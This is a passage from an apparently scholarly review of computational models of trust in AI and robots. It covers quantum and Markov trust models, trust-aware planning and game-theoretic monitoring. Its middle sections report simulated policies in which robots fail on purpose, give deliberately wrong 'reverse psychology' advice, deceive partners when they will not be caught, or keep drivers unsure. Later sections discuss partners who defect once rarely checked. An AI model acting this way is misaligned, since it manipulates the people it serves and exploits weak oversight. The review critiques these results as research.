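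A quantum model gives each route to delegation an amplitude, a number whose squared size is a probability. The amplitudes here have sizes of 0.65 (agree, then delegate) and 0.20 (disagree, then delegate). When people state their agreement or disagreement, the model squares the amplitudes and then adds them, which gives the ordinary total. When nobody asks, it adds them first and then squares, which leaves an extra term:

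P(delegate) = 0.464 + 2 × √(0.423 × 0.040) × cos θ = 0.464 + 0.26 cos θ

The last part is the interference term, and θ is the angle between the two amplitudes. Setting cos θ to −0.2 gives the observed delegation rate of 41.2%. But θ is a free parameter that could be adjusted to match any rate from 20% to 73%, so the match is no evidence for the model.

The simplest quantum model has one testable constraint. With two possible answers to each question, the delegation rates after agreeing and after disagreeing must add up to 100%. Humr and Canan note that this fails in their data, where the rates add up to 74% at 5 seconds, and move to a model with more states.

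Delegation was higher with the intermediate judgement at six of the seven time limits. From the shortest limit to the longest, the differences were 5.2, 2.5, 1.0, −0.5, 4.2, 2.7 and 3.2 percentage points. Humr and Canan call this a consistent boost to trust but report no significance test. Their design yields about 290 ratings per group at each time limit, so the standard error of each difference is about 4 points, and more if each person's ratings tend to be similar. The average difference of 2.6 points is less than twice its standard error. Cut-offs below 75 gave larger differences, so the effect may be real, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. More delegation would not have been an improvement, since the simulated AI was right only 48% of the time.

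### Random walks and quantum walks

The same idea can describe trust that changes over many interactions. In a Markov random walk, a person is always at one definite level of trust, even if the researcher doesn't know which. Each interaction may move them to a neighbouring level. If p(t) lists the probabilities of the levels at time t, and K contains the rates of moving between them, then

p(t) = e^(tK) p(0)

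In a quantum walk, the person is in a superposition, which means that every level has an amplitude at once. The amplitudes ψ(t) change according to

ψ(t) = e^(−itH) ψ(0)

and the probability of reporting level x is |ψₓ(t)|². The matrix H, called the Hamiltonian, has entries that push the amplitudes towards high or low levels and others that spread them to neighbouring levels. Humr and Canan repeat an analogy for the difference. The Markov probabilities behave like sand that the wind piles up against a wall, where it stays. The quantum probabilities behave like water, which hits the wall and sloshes back.

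Roeder, Hoyte and colleagues (2023), in *A Quantum Model of Trust Calibration in Human–AI Interactions*, compared the two. Participants judged whether 560 faces were real or computer-generated, and after each answer saw the verdict of a supposed AI, which was a program that agreed with them on 75% of trials, whatever they had answered. After every 28 faces they rated its reliability from 0 to 100. Seven people took part, and the paper shows the results of one. The researchers tried parameter values by hand instead of fitting them formally. The table gives each model's typical error on a scale of 11 levels.

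| Version | Markov error | Quantum error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All levels equally likely at the start | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Start centred on the person's first rating | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| As above, with a direct link between the top and bottom levels in the quantum model | 1.00 | 1.28 |

Roeder and colleagues conclude that the quantum model predicted the ratings better, but it did so in only one of the three comparisons, by 0.08 of a level, which is less than one point on the original scale. The best version of each model had the same error. The researchers argue that a single error figure hides a change in this person's ratings, which swung up and down early on, suiting a quantum walk, and later settled, suiting a Markov walk. They may be right, but they found this pattern in the same ratings they were trying to explain.

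A reviewer of *A Quantum Model of Trust Calibration in Human–AI Interactions* objected that only the quantum model has a direct link between top and bottom, so the models differ in more than whether trust is definite. The researchers fairly answered that two of the three comparisons leave the link out. Adding the link also made the error larger, so it did not give the quantum model an unfair advantage.

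Van der Meer, Hoyte and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the quantum-like dynamics of human reliability ratings in Human-AI interactions*, extended the work to 34 people doing the same task. Their model accounts for whether the AI agreed or disagreed on each trial, which the earlier model did not. One Hamiltonian pushes trust up after agreement, another pushes it down after disagreement, and a neutral one covers trials where the person didn't answer in time. Each rating collapses the superposition, so the next block starts from amplitudes centred on that rating. With four parameters fitted to each person, the average error was 0.3 to 0.6 on a ten-level scale, or 3 to 6 points out of 100.

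The model seems accurate, but van der Meer and colleagues did not compare it with a Markov model or with a guess that each rating would repeat the last one. The second comparison matters because the model restarts from the last rating every time, and one fitted parameter can slow its changes almost to a standstill, so it can come close to repeating the last rating if nothing else fits better. The researchers also fitted and tested the model on the same ratings.

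Other models combine both kinds of walk. In an open quantum system, the superposition fades as the person interacts with their surroundings, and the quantum walk gradually becomes a Markov one. Humr and Canan fitted such a model, with five parameters, to their 14 average delegation ratings. The parameter that sets the mixture was 0.21, where 0 is purely quantum and 1 is purely Markov. They compared the fit with their own earlier modelling but not with a fitted Markov model, so the 0.21 is weak evidence about how people think.

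Blutner and beim Graben (2014), in *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition*, warned that quantum models introduce parameters that researchers can fit to data without explaining anything. One remedy is to measure a parameter independently, which Roeder and colleagues hope to do with recordings of brain activity. Their recordings showed a larger response when the AI disagreed with the participant, but disagreement was also rarer than agreement, and rare events tend to produce this response anyway.

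### Commitment, anchoring and other classical explanations

Tull and Ozawa show that an interference effect would rule out only classical models in which answering a question reveals a person's state without changing it. They also prove that a classical model in which answering changes the state can reproduce essentially any results from questions asked in sequence. Such a model needs no superposition, because the person has a definite level of trust before and after each answer.

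There are several psychological reasons why judging the AI's label first might change how often people delegate to it. The most likely one in Humr and Canan's experiment is commitment. Someone who has just said that the AI is right may feel bound to let it decide. Saying it is wrong should make people less willing, but between 62% and 86% of answers agreed with the AI, so average delegation would rise. The two time limits with the least agreement (62% and 68%) also had the two smallest differences in delegation. Commitment would produce this pattern, but with only seven noisy differences, the pattern could easily be due to chance. Having to judge the labels may also have made people look at them more carefully.

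When people give repeated ratings, the obvious alternative to a quantum explanation is anchoring, in which people stay close to a number they have already given. The collapse in van der Meer and colleagues' model has much the same effect, because it makes the last reported number the starting point for the next.

The best evidence against commitment comes from experiments without AI. *Markov versus quantum dynamic models of belief change during evidence monitoring* (Busemeyer, Kvam and Pleskac, 2019) describes an earlier study by Kvam and colleagues in which nine people each watched more than 2,500 displays of moving dots and rated their confidence about the direction of movement. On some trials they first had to choose left or right, and on others they pressed a button they had been told to press. Six of the nine showed interference. Their confidence was less extreme after a choice, whereas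 commitment should have made it more extreme. A quantum model outperformed a Markov model with the same number of parameters for seven of the nine.

In Busemeyer and colleagues' own experiment, 11 people gave two confidence ratings per display instead of a choice and a rating. The first rating had a statistically clear effect on the second only at the hardest of four difficulty levels. The researchers fitted each model to ratings at two timings and used it to predict ratings at a third, a stricter test than any of the trust studies applied. The quantum model predicted better than the basic Markov model at all four levels. When they added a parameter to the Markov model to let the strength of the evidence vary between trials, it predicted better than the quantum model at the two easier levels and slightly worse at the two harder ones.

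These experiments are much better controlled than the ones on AI, and they make it plausible that answering a question can change a later judgement in ways that commitment doesn't explain. But the effect in the first dot experiment was in the opposite direction to the boost that Humr and Canan report, so it doesn't support a quantum explanation of that boost.

### Predictions that would separate the accounts

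The two studies of reliability ratings can't test for interference, because every participant gave a rating after every block. Such a test would need a second group that sees the same trials but gives only the final rating. If the two groups' final ratings had the same distribution, there would be no interference to explain.

If they differed, commitment and interference could still be told apart with pictures on which most people think the AI is wrong. Suppose only 30% of people agree with the AI's labels, and the delegation rates after agreeing and after disagreeing are the same as before. The quantum formula, with the angle that fitted the 5-second data, predicts a delegation rate of 22% without the intermediate judgement and 28% with it. Asking for the judgement would therefore still raise delegation, whereas commitment should lower it, since most people would just have declared the AI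 wrong. The test works only if researchers fix the angle in advance, because the formula will fit almost any result if they can choose a new angle for every set of pictures.

Question order allows a test with no angle to choose. In an opinion poll that Tull and Ozawa discuss, 49.0% of people answered yes to questions about both Bill Clinton and Al Gore when the Clinton question came first, and 56.3% when the Gore question did. The standard quantum models of yes-no questions imply that

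P(yes to both) + P(no to both)

is the same in either order. A rise of 7.3 points in double yeses therefore requires an equal fall in double noes. Many polls satisfy this equality. Researchers could ask people whether they trust the AI's judgement and whether they trust their own, in both orders. If order mattered and the equality failed, these quantum models would be wrong about trust. If it held, that would be encouraging but not decisive, because some classical models satisfy it too.

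If someone says that they trust the AI, answers a question about their own ability, and is then asked about the AI again, they will probably repeat their first answer. Tull and Ozawa point out that these standard quantum models can't account for both such repeated answers and order effects. More general quantum models can account for both, but so can classical models in which answering changes the state.

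Tull and Ozawa argue that to exclude classical models altogether, researchers would have to study pairs of judgements made in parallel, not just questions asked in sequence. The researchers would look for correlations that violate a Bell inequality, a limit on correlations that holds whenever each answer depends only on its own question and on a state the two judgements share. Physicists can keep two particles far apart to stop one measurement from affecting the other, but it is much harder to stop a person's thinking about one question from affecting their answer to another.

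## Machines that plan around human trust

If a machine can estimate how much someone trusts it, its designers can make it act on that estimate. It might postpone a risky task until the person has seen it succeed at easy ones, or withhold advice that the person is likely to misuse. Much of this research uses robots, because a person can see what a robot is about to do and step in.

### Clearing a table

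Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2020), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied a person and a robot arm clearing three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it continue or intervenes and moves the object themselves. The team earns points for each object:

| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Glass |
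| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person intervenes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues treat the task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard framework for planning when part of the situation is hidden. The robot observes which objects are left but not the person's trust, θ, which has seven levels, so it keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each level. A policy is a rule that gives the robot's next action for every combination of remaining objects and belief. The best policy maximises the expected total reward over the whole task, with rewards discounted by 1% per step.

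To plan, the robot needs a model of the person. If the person thinks the robot will succeed with an object with probability p, the model's decision rule is

P(let it continue) = S(p × reward for success + (1 − p) × reward for failure)

where S(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The estimate p rises with trust, at a rate that Chen and colleagues fitted separately for each type of object. For the glass, the number in brackets is 12p − 9, so the person is more likely than not to intervene unless they think the robot will succeed at least 75% of the time. The rule gives these chances of letting the robot continue:

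| Person's estimate p | Bottle | Can | Glass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| 90% | 71% | 80% | 86% |

Trust matters a lot for the glass and hardly at all for the bottles. Suppose the robot never fails, but the person estimates its chance of success at 60%. If the robot reaches for the glass immediately, it earns 3 × 0.14 = 0.43 points on average. If it first raises the estimate to 90% by moving other objects, it earns an average of 2.57 points for the glass.

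The robot revises its belief after each move:

new belief(θ′) ∝ Σ P(θ′ | θ, outcome) × P(person's choice | θ, object) × old belief(θ)

The sum runs over all levels of θ. The person's choice makes some levels of trust more likely than others, and the outcome then changes trust according to a linear equation with random noise. The choice reveals more about trust when the object is risky. If the robot initially assigns equal probability to estimates of 60% and 90%, the probability of the higher estimate rises to only 52% when the person lets it take a bottle, but to 86% when the person lets it take the glass.

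Chen and colleagues fitted the model to 222 online participants, who watched videos of the robot, chose whether to intervene and rated their trust. The log-likelihood, which measures how probable a model makes the observed choices (higher is better), was −156.40 without trust and −153.37 with it. The version with trust has at least three more parameters, and under Akaike's criterion, a common rule for comparing models, each should raise the log-likelihood by at least 1. The gain of 3.03 is therefore barely enough to justify including trust as a hidden variable, although the whole planning method depends on it.

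The researchers then tested the policy on 201 people online and 20 people with a real robot, which never failed. For half the participants, the robot followed a "myopic" policy that ignored changes in trust and took the glass first, then the can, then the bottles. For the others, it followed the trust-aware policy, which started with the bottles and left the glass until last. Online, the trust-aware policy reduced interventions by 54% for the can and 31% for the glass. With the real robot, it reduced them by 100% for the can and 71% for the glass. Teams with the trust-aware robot scored significantly higher in both experiments.

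Average trust was nevertheless similar under the two policies. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early success raises trust more than a late one. On their account, the myopic robot gained more trust when people let it move the glass or can at the start, and this made up for the extra interventions. The trust-aware robot did better because it reached for the glass when trust was already high. It may not have needed to estimate trust, since a fixed rule of moving the least breakable objects first would have produced much the same order.

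### Failing on purpose

The planning method gives stranger results when the robot is unreliable. Chen and colleagues simulated a robot that drops the glass 90% of the time. Letting it try loses 7.8 points on average, so the person should intervene. The researchers also allowed the robot to fail deliberately with any object, and cut the reward for moving a bottle from 1 point to 0.3.

The best policy starts with the can, because the person's reaction shows how much they trust the robot. If the person intervenes, trust is already low and the robot does not need to reduce it. If the person lets it continue, the robot drops the bottles on purpose so that the person is more likely to intervene when it reaches for the glass.

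A policy that maximises trust starts with the glass instead, because trust is lowest at the beginning and the person is most likely to intervene before the robot can fail. If the person doesn't intervene, an early failure also reduces trust less than a later one. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy averaged −1.65 points, compared with −1.36 for the policy that maximises performance, so maximising trust can make the team perform worse.

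Deliberate failure is worthwhile partly because the bottles earn so few points in this version. Dropping all three loses at most 0.9 points, so it is worthwhile if it makes the person about 12 percentage points less likely to leave the glass to the robot. With the original reward, it could lose 3 points and would have to lower that likelihood by 38 percentage points. The simulated robot also could not warn the person or leave the glass alone, either of which would have been simpler. Chen and colleagues did not test deliberate failure on people.

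### Accurate trust and manipulation

One objection is that such a robot manipulates people. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts often distinguish manipulation, which influences people without their fully knowing or understanding it, from rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments to bring people to beliefs they can endorse. By this standard, dropping a bottle on purpose is manipulation, since it works only if the person mistakes it for a real failure.

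The usual reply is that the aim is accurate trust. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) argues that designers should try to align people's trust with what a robot can do, instead of simply trying to increase it. Chen and colleagues defend their policy similarly, arguing that someone who would have left the glass to the robot was trusting it too much and makes the right decision after seeing it drop the bottles.

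This reply is only half convincing, because the person now also wrongly thinks the robot is bad at moving bottles. The model can't represent this mistake because it has a single level of trust for everything the robot does. Its reward also counts only points, so the policy makes trust more accurate only when that improves the score. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* recommends that robots share their capabilities, limitations and confidence. A warning about the glass would lead to the same decision without creating the false belief about bottles.

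Starting with the bottles is much easier to defend when the robot is reliable. The person may not know why the robot chose that order, but every success is real, and they end up with a more accurate opinion of the robot.

### Policies that exploit people's reactions

A planner can also learn to exploit distrust. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that scouts 15 sites for threats and advises a person whether to put on heavy protective gear. They compared two assumptions: that a person with low trust ignores the advice, or that the person does the opposite.

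If the planner assumes that a distrustful person does the opposite of what the robot recommends, the best policy for that person is to recommend the opposite of what the robot's sensors suggest. A person with very low trust is then as easy to steer as one with very high trust, so the policy gives bad advice in order to lower trust further. This manipulation disappears if the planner instead assumes that distrustful people ignore the robot.

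To correct the manipulation, the researchers added a bonus for advice that turned out to be right, worth about 30 points at the first site and almost nothing by the last. With an accurate robot and an initial trust of 0.67, the bonus raised the team's losses from injuries and delay only slightly, from 798 points to 801. When trust started at 0.33, the losses rose from 768 to 833, while final trust rose from 0.22 to 0.35. Even with the bonus, the robot went back to manipulation at the last site, where it had no future interactions left.

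The team can also lose more points when the planner misjudges how distrustful people respond to advice. With the low starting trust and no bonus, the team loses 809 points if the planner expects people to do the opposite but they actually ignore the advice, compared with 711 if the planner's assumption is right. Guo, Shi and Yang cite research in which people do the opposite of what other people suggest, but their own study has no human participants, so it can't show that anyone treats robots this way.

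Rewarding trust itself is a less reliable remedy. *ToP-ToM* (Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi, 2023) simulates a card game in which an opponent puts cards face down and may lie about them. A robot that knows the truth advises its partner whether to accuse the opponent of cheating. A robot trained only to win successfully used reverse psychology on distrustful partners 3,484 times when the opponent was cheating and 454 times when the opponent was honest. Adding a reward for trust that applied only when trust was low reduced the first count to 192 but raised the second to 1,468.

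The total fell by more than half, but deception more than tripled in the cases where it was hardest to detect. If the opponent is honest and the partner makes no accusation, the cards stay face down and nobody discovers that the robot's advice was wrong. The partner's accuracy also fell from 74% to 63%, only slightly above the 61% with random advice. Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi see this as a better balance between trust and performance, but it looks more like a warning that a machine rewarded for being trusted can learn to deceive people when they won't find out. Guo, Shi and Yang's bonus is safer in this respect because it rewards correct advice, whatever the person believes.

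A machine can exploit how people react without deceiving them. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) observes that people often assume a robot acts rationally and infer its goal from its actions. In the paper's model and user study, robots that took this assumption into account communicated more through their actions, and users became more involved.

### When the person is in the way

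In the table-clearing task, the robot and the person want the same outcome. In traffic, they may not. Drivers who learn that an automated car always gives way may stop letting it merge. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, built a controller for this problem. It estimates φ, the driver's belief that the car will yield, and H, the uncertainty of that belief in bits, which runs from 0 to 1. The controller then tries to reduce one of two costs:

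influence cost = 0.8 × (1 − H)² + 0.2 × φ²

trust cost = 0.9 × H² + 0.1 × (1 − φ)²

The influence cost is 0.39 when a driver is 90% sure that the car will yield, and 0.05 when the driver thinks it equally likely to yield or not. Minimising this cost therefore keeps drivers unsure whether the car will yield. Minimising the trust cost makes the car predictable and accommodating. An adaptive version switches from minimising the trust cost to minimising the influence cost when the car succeeds in fewer than three of its last five merges or φ rises above 0.7, and switches back once neither condition holds.

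Thirty people drove a simulator through 20 merges with each version. On a seven-point scale, median trust was 5 for the trust-only car, 2 for the influence-only car and 3 for the adaptive car. The adaptive car got drivers to yield about as well as the influence-only car did and recovered some of the lost trust, but drivers rated their discomfort at 5 with both cars. Designers can't defend this method as a way to make trust accurate, because it works by making the car hard to predict.

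A car can also influence drivers by signalling what it intends to do. In *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* (2025), a car and a human driver arrive at an intersection at about the same time, and the driver updates her belief about whether the car will wait:

new belief = (1 − θ) × old belief + θ × belief of someone who fully trusts the signal

Suppose a driver first thinks there is a 40% chance that the car will wait, and the car's signal would raise that to 90% if she fully trusted it. If her trust θ is 0.5, she moves to 65%, halfway between the two. The model keeps θ fixed during an encounter, so it doesn't account for how a misleading signal could lower her trust the next time.

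A planner can also be restrained by writing limits on trust into its task. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that must visit three intersections in order, never let the driver's trust fall to the lowest of seven levels, and arrive with at least a 50% probability that trust is 6 or 7. The planner looks for the policy most likely to meet all these conditions. The researchers tested the approach with 21 people in a driving simulator. These limits stop a planner from sacrificing trust to save time, but they require high trust even if the car drives badly, so they don't ensure calibration.

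### Acting on the trust gap

To calibrate trust, a system has to compare a person's trust with its own trustworthiness while it is running. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021) proposes a rule for robots. If the person overestimates the robot's reliability, the robot gives a cue to reduce trust, and if the person underestimates it, the robot tries to repair trust. The cues can be spoken, visual or physical. *Adjust for Trust* proposes that an AI assistant change its behaviour only when trust is above or below set thresholds.

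Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that tries to do this for hiring, financial and legal tasks. At each step it calculates

trust gap = H − M

where H now stands for the estimate of the user's trust and M for the estimate of the system's trustworthiness. A gap above a threshold counts as over-trust, and a gap equally far below zero counts as under-trust. The threshold was 0.08 for hiring, 0.07 for finance and 0.06 for law, with lower values meant for riskier work.

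The chatbot calculates M with Dempster–Shafer theory, which divides belief among "trustworthy", "untrustworthy" and "undecided" and combines new evidence with old. It starts with 0.85 on trustworthy and 0.15 on undecided. Adding half of the undecided share to the trustworthy share gives M = 0.925, which is the underlying language model's score on a general knowledge test. H depends mostly on whether the user accepts the chatbot's answers (a weight of about 85%) and partly on the user's ratings, so it measures reliance more than trust.

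Fifteen people used the chatbot for a total of 144 steps. A hidden researcher inserted faults and corrections, and judged how much each should affect M. Every session began in under-trust, because the users' questionnaires gave H between 0.54 and 0.75, well below 0.925. The system found a gap large enough to act on in 103 of the 144 steps. Legal tasks were the riskiest and had the smallest threshold, but their rate was the lowest, at 64%, because their gaps were smaller.

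Of 25 inserted faults, 16 left H unchanged. A fixed warning to check the output left H unchanged in 21 of the 26 over-trust steps where it appeared on its own. Corrections narrowed the gap between H and M in all 6 cases of over-trust in which the researcher used them, while additional explanations narrowed it in only 1 of 4. But the gap narrowed after corrections because each one automatically raises M, the system's score. H also rose in 3 of the 6 cases, so these results are no evidence that corrections make people more cautious. Ding and colleagues want the next version to begin with evidence about the task at hand, and to record what produced each estimate so that it can identify whether H or M needs to change.

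### Choosing whose advice to follow

*Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) uses a contextual bandit instead of estimating trust. A contextual bandit is an algorithm that repeatedly chooses an option and learns from the rewards which option is best in each context. Here the options are the possible answers, and the context includes the details of the case, the opinions of the person and the AI, and the team's final answer. The algorithm estimates the best answer and labels each opinion as worth trusting if it agrees with that answer.

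One of the three algorithms they tested, LinUCB, picks the answer with the highest value of

predicted reward + √(xᵀA⁻¹x)

The predicted reward is a weighted sum of the items in x. The matrix A records the contexts in which the algorithm has already tried that answer, so the square-root term is larger in unfamiliar contexts, which encourages exploration. The other two algorithms use a decision tree and a neural network.

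Henrique and Santos ran all three on recorded decisions from earlier experiments. The table shows what share of the maximum possible reward the original human-AI teams, the AI alone and the best bandit each earned. The row on defendants covers people who gave their own estimate before seeing the AI's.

| Task | Teams | AI alone | Best bandit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting second dates | 64% | 70% | 96% (LinUCB) |
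| Predicting whether released defendants break their terms | 58% | 60% | 68% (decision tree) |
| Diagnosing bowel lesions | 69% | 73% | 91% (neural network) |

The study reports reward increases of 10% to 38%, roughly the improvement over the AI alone. These results probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. The bowel data contain 8,619 judgements of only 504 videos, about 17 each, so the algorithm may have learned to recognise individual cases. A poor choice of algorithm can also lower the reward. On the defendant data, the neural network earned only 50%, less than the original teams.

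The decision tree's success with defendants may not involve trust. Its score was the same in all 100 random orderings of the data, which would happen if it always gave the same answer. The scoring also favours extreme answers. If a defendant has a 30% chance of breaking the terms, predicting 30% scores 58 points on average, while predicting 0% scores 70. Predicting no risk for anyone would match the tree's score exactly if 67.7% of the defendants kept to their terms.

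The data on defendants come from Noti and Chen, who withheld advice more directly. Their algorithm shows the AI's estimate only when it predicts that the estimate will improve the person's final answer. Henrique and Santos say that this improved team performance. Under Noti and Chen's scoring, however, these teams earned 57.5 points per case, compared with 57.8 for people who always saw the AI's estimate after giving their own. That scoring penalises honest estimates of risk, so it is a poor test of whether withholding advice helped.

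Nobody in the bandit study saw the algorithm's recommendations, and one of the algorithm's inputs was the final decision it was supposed to guide. A live version would have to work without that input. It would also have to deal with the effect of its advice on how people respond later, which a POMDP can represent and a contextual bandit leaves out. For example, if an assistant gives advice only when the advice is predicted to help, users may start to treat the absence of advice as approval.

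## Game theory: trusting, checking and the developer's incentives

Game theory is the mathematics of choices that depend on each other. People choose how closely to watch a system, the company that builds it chooses how much to spend on safety, and the best choice for each depends on what the other does. The planning methods above instead treat a person's reactions as a fixed rule that a machine can learn.

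### The trust game

The standard game for studying trust comes from a 1995 experiment by the economists Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe. One player, the trustor, receives some money and can send any part of it to an anonymous trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee chooses how much to return. A selfish trustee returns nothing, so a trustor who expects selfishness sends nothing. These choices are the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing only their own choice. But in experiments, people usually send something.

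*Towards Machines that Trust* (Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz, 2023) calculates when a trustor gains by sending money to a trustee. Suppose the experimenter multiplies the money by K, and the trustee returns a fraction α of the multiplied amount with probability p and otherwise returns nothing. Each unit sent brings back αpK on average, so the trustor should send everything if αpK is above 1 and nothing if it is below 1. If K is 3, a trustee who returns half the money half the time returns an average of 0.75 per unit sent, and one who returns half the money 80% of the time returns an average of 1.2.

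The amount sent in a trust game is meant to measure trust, but it is also the cooperative act that trust is supposed to explain. Someone might send money because they are generous or like to gamble. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) finds the same confusion in models of AI governance that treat adopting an AI system as trusting it. A company that doesn't much trust an AI coding tool can still adopt it and review every line it writes.

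### Trust as checking less often

*When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) instead defines trust as checking a partner less often. It uses a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Each player earns 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the other loses 1. A sales chatbot might cooperate by recommending what suits the customer and defect by pushing needless warranties.

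A tit-for-tat player starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. This requires checking the partner's move every round, and each check deducts 0.25 points. A trusting cooperator starts the same way, but once the partner has made three more cooperative moves than defections, the player keeps cooperating and checks only 25% of the time. If a check reveals a defection, the player returns to tit-for-tat. Over 50 rounds with a cooperative partner, the trusting player makes about 15 checks instead of 50 and ends with almost 9 more points.

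The danger is a partner who cooperates until trusted and then defects. A player who checks 25% of the time catches this partner after four rounds on average. The partner gains 8 points from those rounds but would have earned 47 by cooperating to the end. If the player checked only 1% of the time, the partner would defect for about 38 rounds and gain 75 points.

Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players who tend to copy higher scorers and occasionally try a new strategy at random. Trusting cooperators were the most common type when each check deducted up to about 0.3 points from the checker's score. When the deduction was large, players who always defected took over. Trusting cooperators also did better in long relationships. In short ones, they succeeded only at moderate stakes, because checking wasn't worth the lost points at low stakes and a single betrayal gained too many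 points at very high stakes.

A moderate checking rate worked best, since frequent checks waste money and rare ones invite exploitation. Trusting strategies usually increased cooperation, but they reduced it when checks were cheap and trusting players rarely checked. In that case, everyone would have been better off with plain tit-for-tat.

Trust defined this way is easy to measure, but it is a behaviour rather than an attitude. If checking takes more time or money, people check less, and this counts as more trust even if their opinion of the system hasn't changed.

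Zahedi (2023), in *Computational Accounts of Trust in Human AI Interaction*, measured trust and monitoring in 62 students who supervised a simulated robot for ten rounds. Students earned 100 points when the robot succeeded. If they watched it, they could earn 50 points for stopping it when it went wrong. They could instead label images for another 100 points, but they lost 200 if the robot failed unwatched. Students watched 67% of the time at the lowest of four trust levels, 63% at the second, 57% at the third and 28% at the highest.

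The large drop in watching at the highest trust level makes sense, because that level covered trust ratings above 0.75 on a 0 to 1 scale, and with these payoffs watching is worthwhile only if the robot's chance of success is below 71%. But the correlation between trust and watching was only −0.21, so trust accounted for about 4% of the variation in who watched. How often people check a system is therefore a poor substitute for asking them how much they trust it.

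### Users and developers

Users and AI developers are in different positions, so Bashir and colleagues built a game that gives them different roles. A developer's system is either safe or unsafe for all r rounds. A user gains b from each round with safe AI and μb from each round with unsafe AI, where μ is negative if unsafe AI is worse than no AI. Each check reduces the user's payoff by ε.

The table shows the five user strategies and their average payoffs per round, using b = 4, equal harm from unsafe AI (μ = −1), ten rounds and ε = 0.5. The last two strategies switch after three rounds and then check 25% of the time, so the share of all rounds in which they check is m = 0.475.

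| User strategy | With a safe developer | With an unsafe developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always use, never check | b = 4 | μb = −4 |
| Never use | 0 | 0 |
| Check every round, stop using if unsafe | b − ε = 3.5 | μb/r − ε = −0.9 |
| As above, but check less after three safe rounds | b − mε = 3.76 | μb/r − ε = −0.9 |
| As above, but check less after three unsafe rounds | b − ε = 3.5 | μb/r − mε = −0.64 |

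Let s be the share of developers who are safe. Never checking earns 4s − 4(1 − s), or 8s − 4, and checking every round earns 3.5s − 0.9(1 − s), or 4.4s − 0.9. Never checking is better when s is above 3.1/3.6, about 86%. In general, it is better when

ε > (1 − s) × (−μ) × b × (1 − 1/r)

The right-hand side is the harm that checking prevents. With the milder harm used in Bashir and colleagues' simulations (μ = −0.2), never checking beats checking every round once 31% of developers are safe.

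Checking every round is never the best of the five strategies, because the trusting user in the fourth row does just as well against unsafe developers and better with safe ones. With equal harm, not using AI is best if fewer than 15% of developers are safe. The strategy that gives up on bad developers is best from 15% to 50%, and the trusting strategy is best from 50% to 93%. Above 93%, never checking is best.

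Developers earn B per round when people use their product. Safety costs them c per round whether or not anyone uses the product, and an unsafe developer pays a penalty v for each round of use. The model applies this penalty even if no user checks, so v is best read as the fine multiplied by the chance that a regulator imposes it. If nobody checks, a safe developer earns B − c and an unsafe one earns B − v, so unsafe development is more profitable when v is less than c.

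With B = 4, c = 0.5 and v = 0.1, the safe developer earns 3.5 and the unsafe one earns 3.9 if no user checks. If every user checks, the unsafe developer loses each user after one round and averages 0.39. Unsafe development earns more than safe development only if more than 89% of users never check. The 11% who check therefore protect everyone else by making safe development the better choice, but each of them could save money by checking less.

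### Three long-run outcomes

Bashir and colleagues then let both populations evolve, so successful strategies spread and others become rarer. Three outcomes are stable, meaning that the populations return to them after a small disturbance.

| Long-run outcome | Condition for stability |
| --- | --- |
| Developers are unsafe and nobody uses AI | Unsafe AI is worse than none (μ < 0) |
| Developers are unsafe and everyone uses AI | Unsafe AI is better than none (μ > 0) and v < c |
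| Developers are safe and everyone uses AI | v > c |

The cost of checking doesn't appear in any of these conditions, and in the good outcome nobody checks. Bashir and colleagues conclude that regulation alone can't prevent bad outcomes. But their conditions imply that a large enough penalty alone would maintain the good outcome once a society has reached it.

Users' checks matter more for reaching widespread use of safe AI. When unsafe AI does net harm, nobody using AI is a stable outcome however large the penalty is, because a developer without customers has no reason to pay for safety. Suppose the penalty is 1, twice the cost of safety. If users never check, safety is profitable only once they make up more than half of the population. If they check every round, 14% is enough, because a safe developer keeps them as customers and an unsafe one loses them.

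In the simulations, which used mild harm and a penalty of 0.1, the behaviour of developers and users depended on the cost of checking. When the cost was low, all developers became safe. At a cost of 0.5, safety and use rose and fell in cycles as users stopped checking, developers took advantage and users started checking again. At a cost of 1, developers became unsafe and people stopped using AI. The safe result at low cost isn't one of the three stable outcomes for such a small penalty, so it may not last.

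Bashir and colleagues repeated the exercise with simulated users and developers who learn from their own results instead of copying others. High checking costs again led to unsafe AI that nobody used, but the cost at which safety collapsed varied. It was 2 in the main version and 1 when the simulated users and developers learned fast and rarely experimented. With more experimentation, 56% of developers were still safe at a cost of 2. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly robust, but a regulator can't use the model to work out how low checking costs need to be.

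### A supervisor and a robot with a cheaper plan

The same conflict arises between one person and one machine when a robot's incentives differ from its supervisor's. *To Monitor Or Not* (Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati, 2019) gives the example of a robot that must bring an employee coffee and a parcel. It can make two trips, or save time by carrying both on one tray, where the coffee might spill on the parcel. Some supervisors would accept the single trip and others would not, and the robot doesn't know which kind it has.

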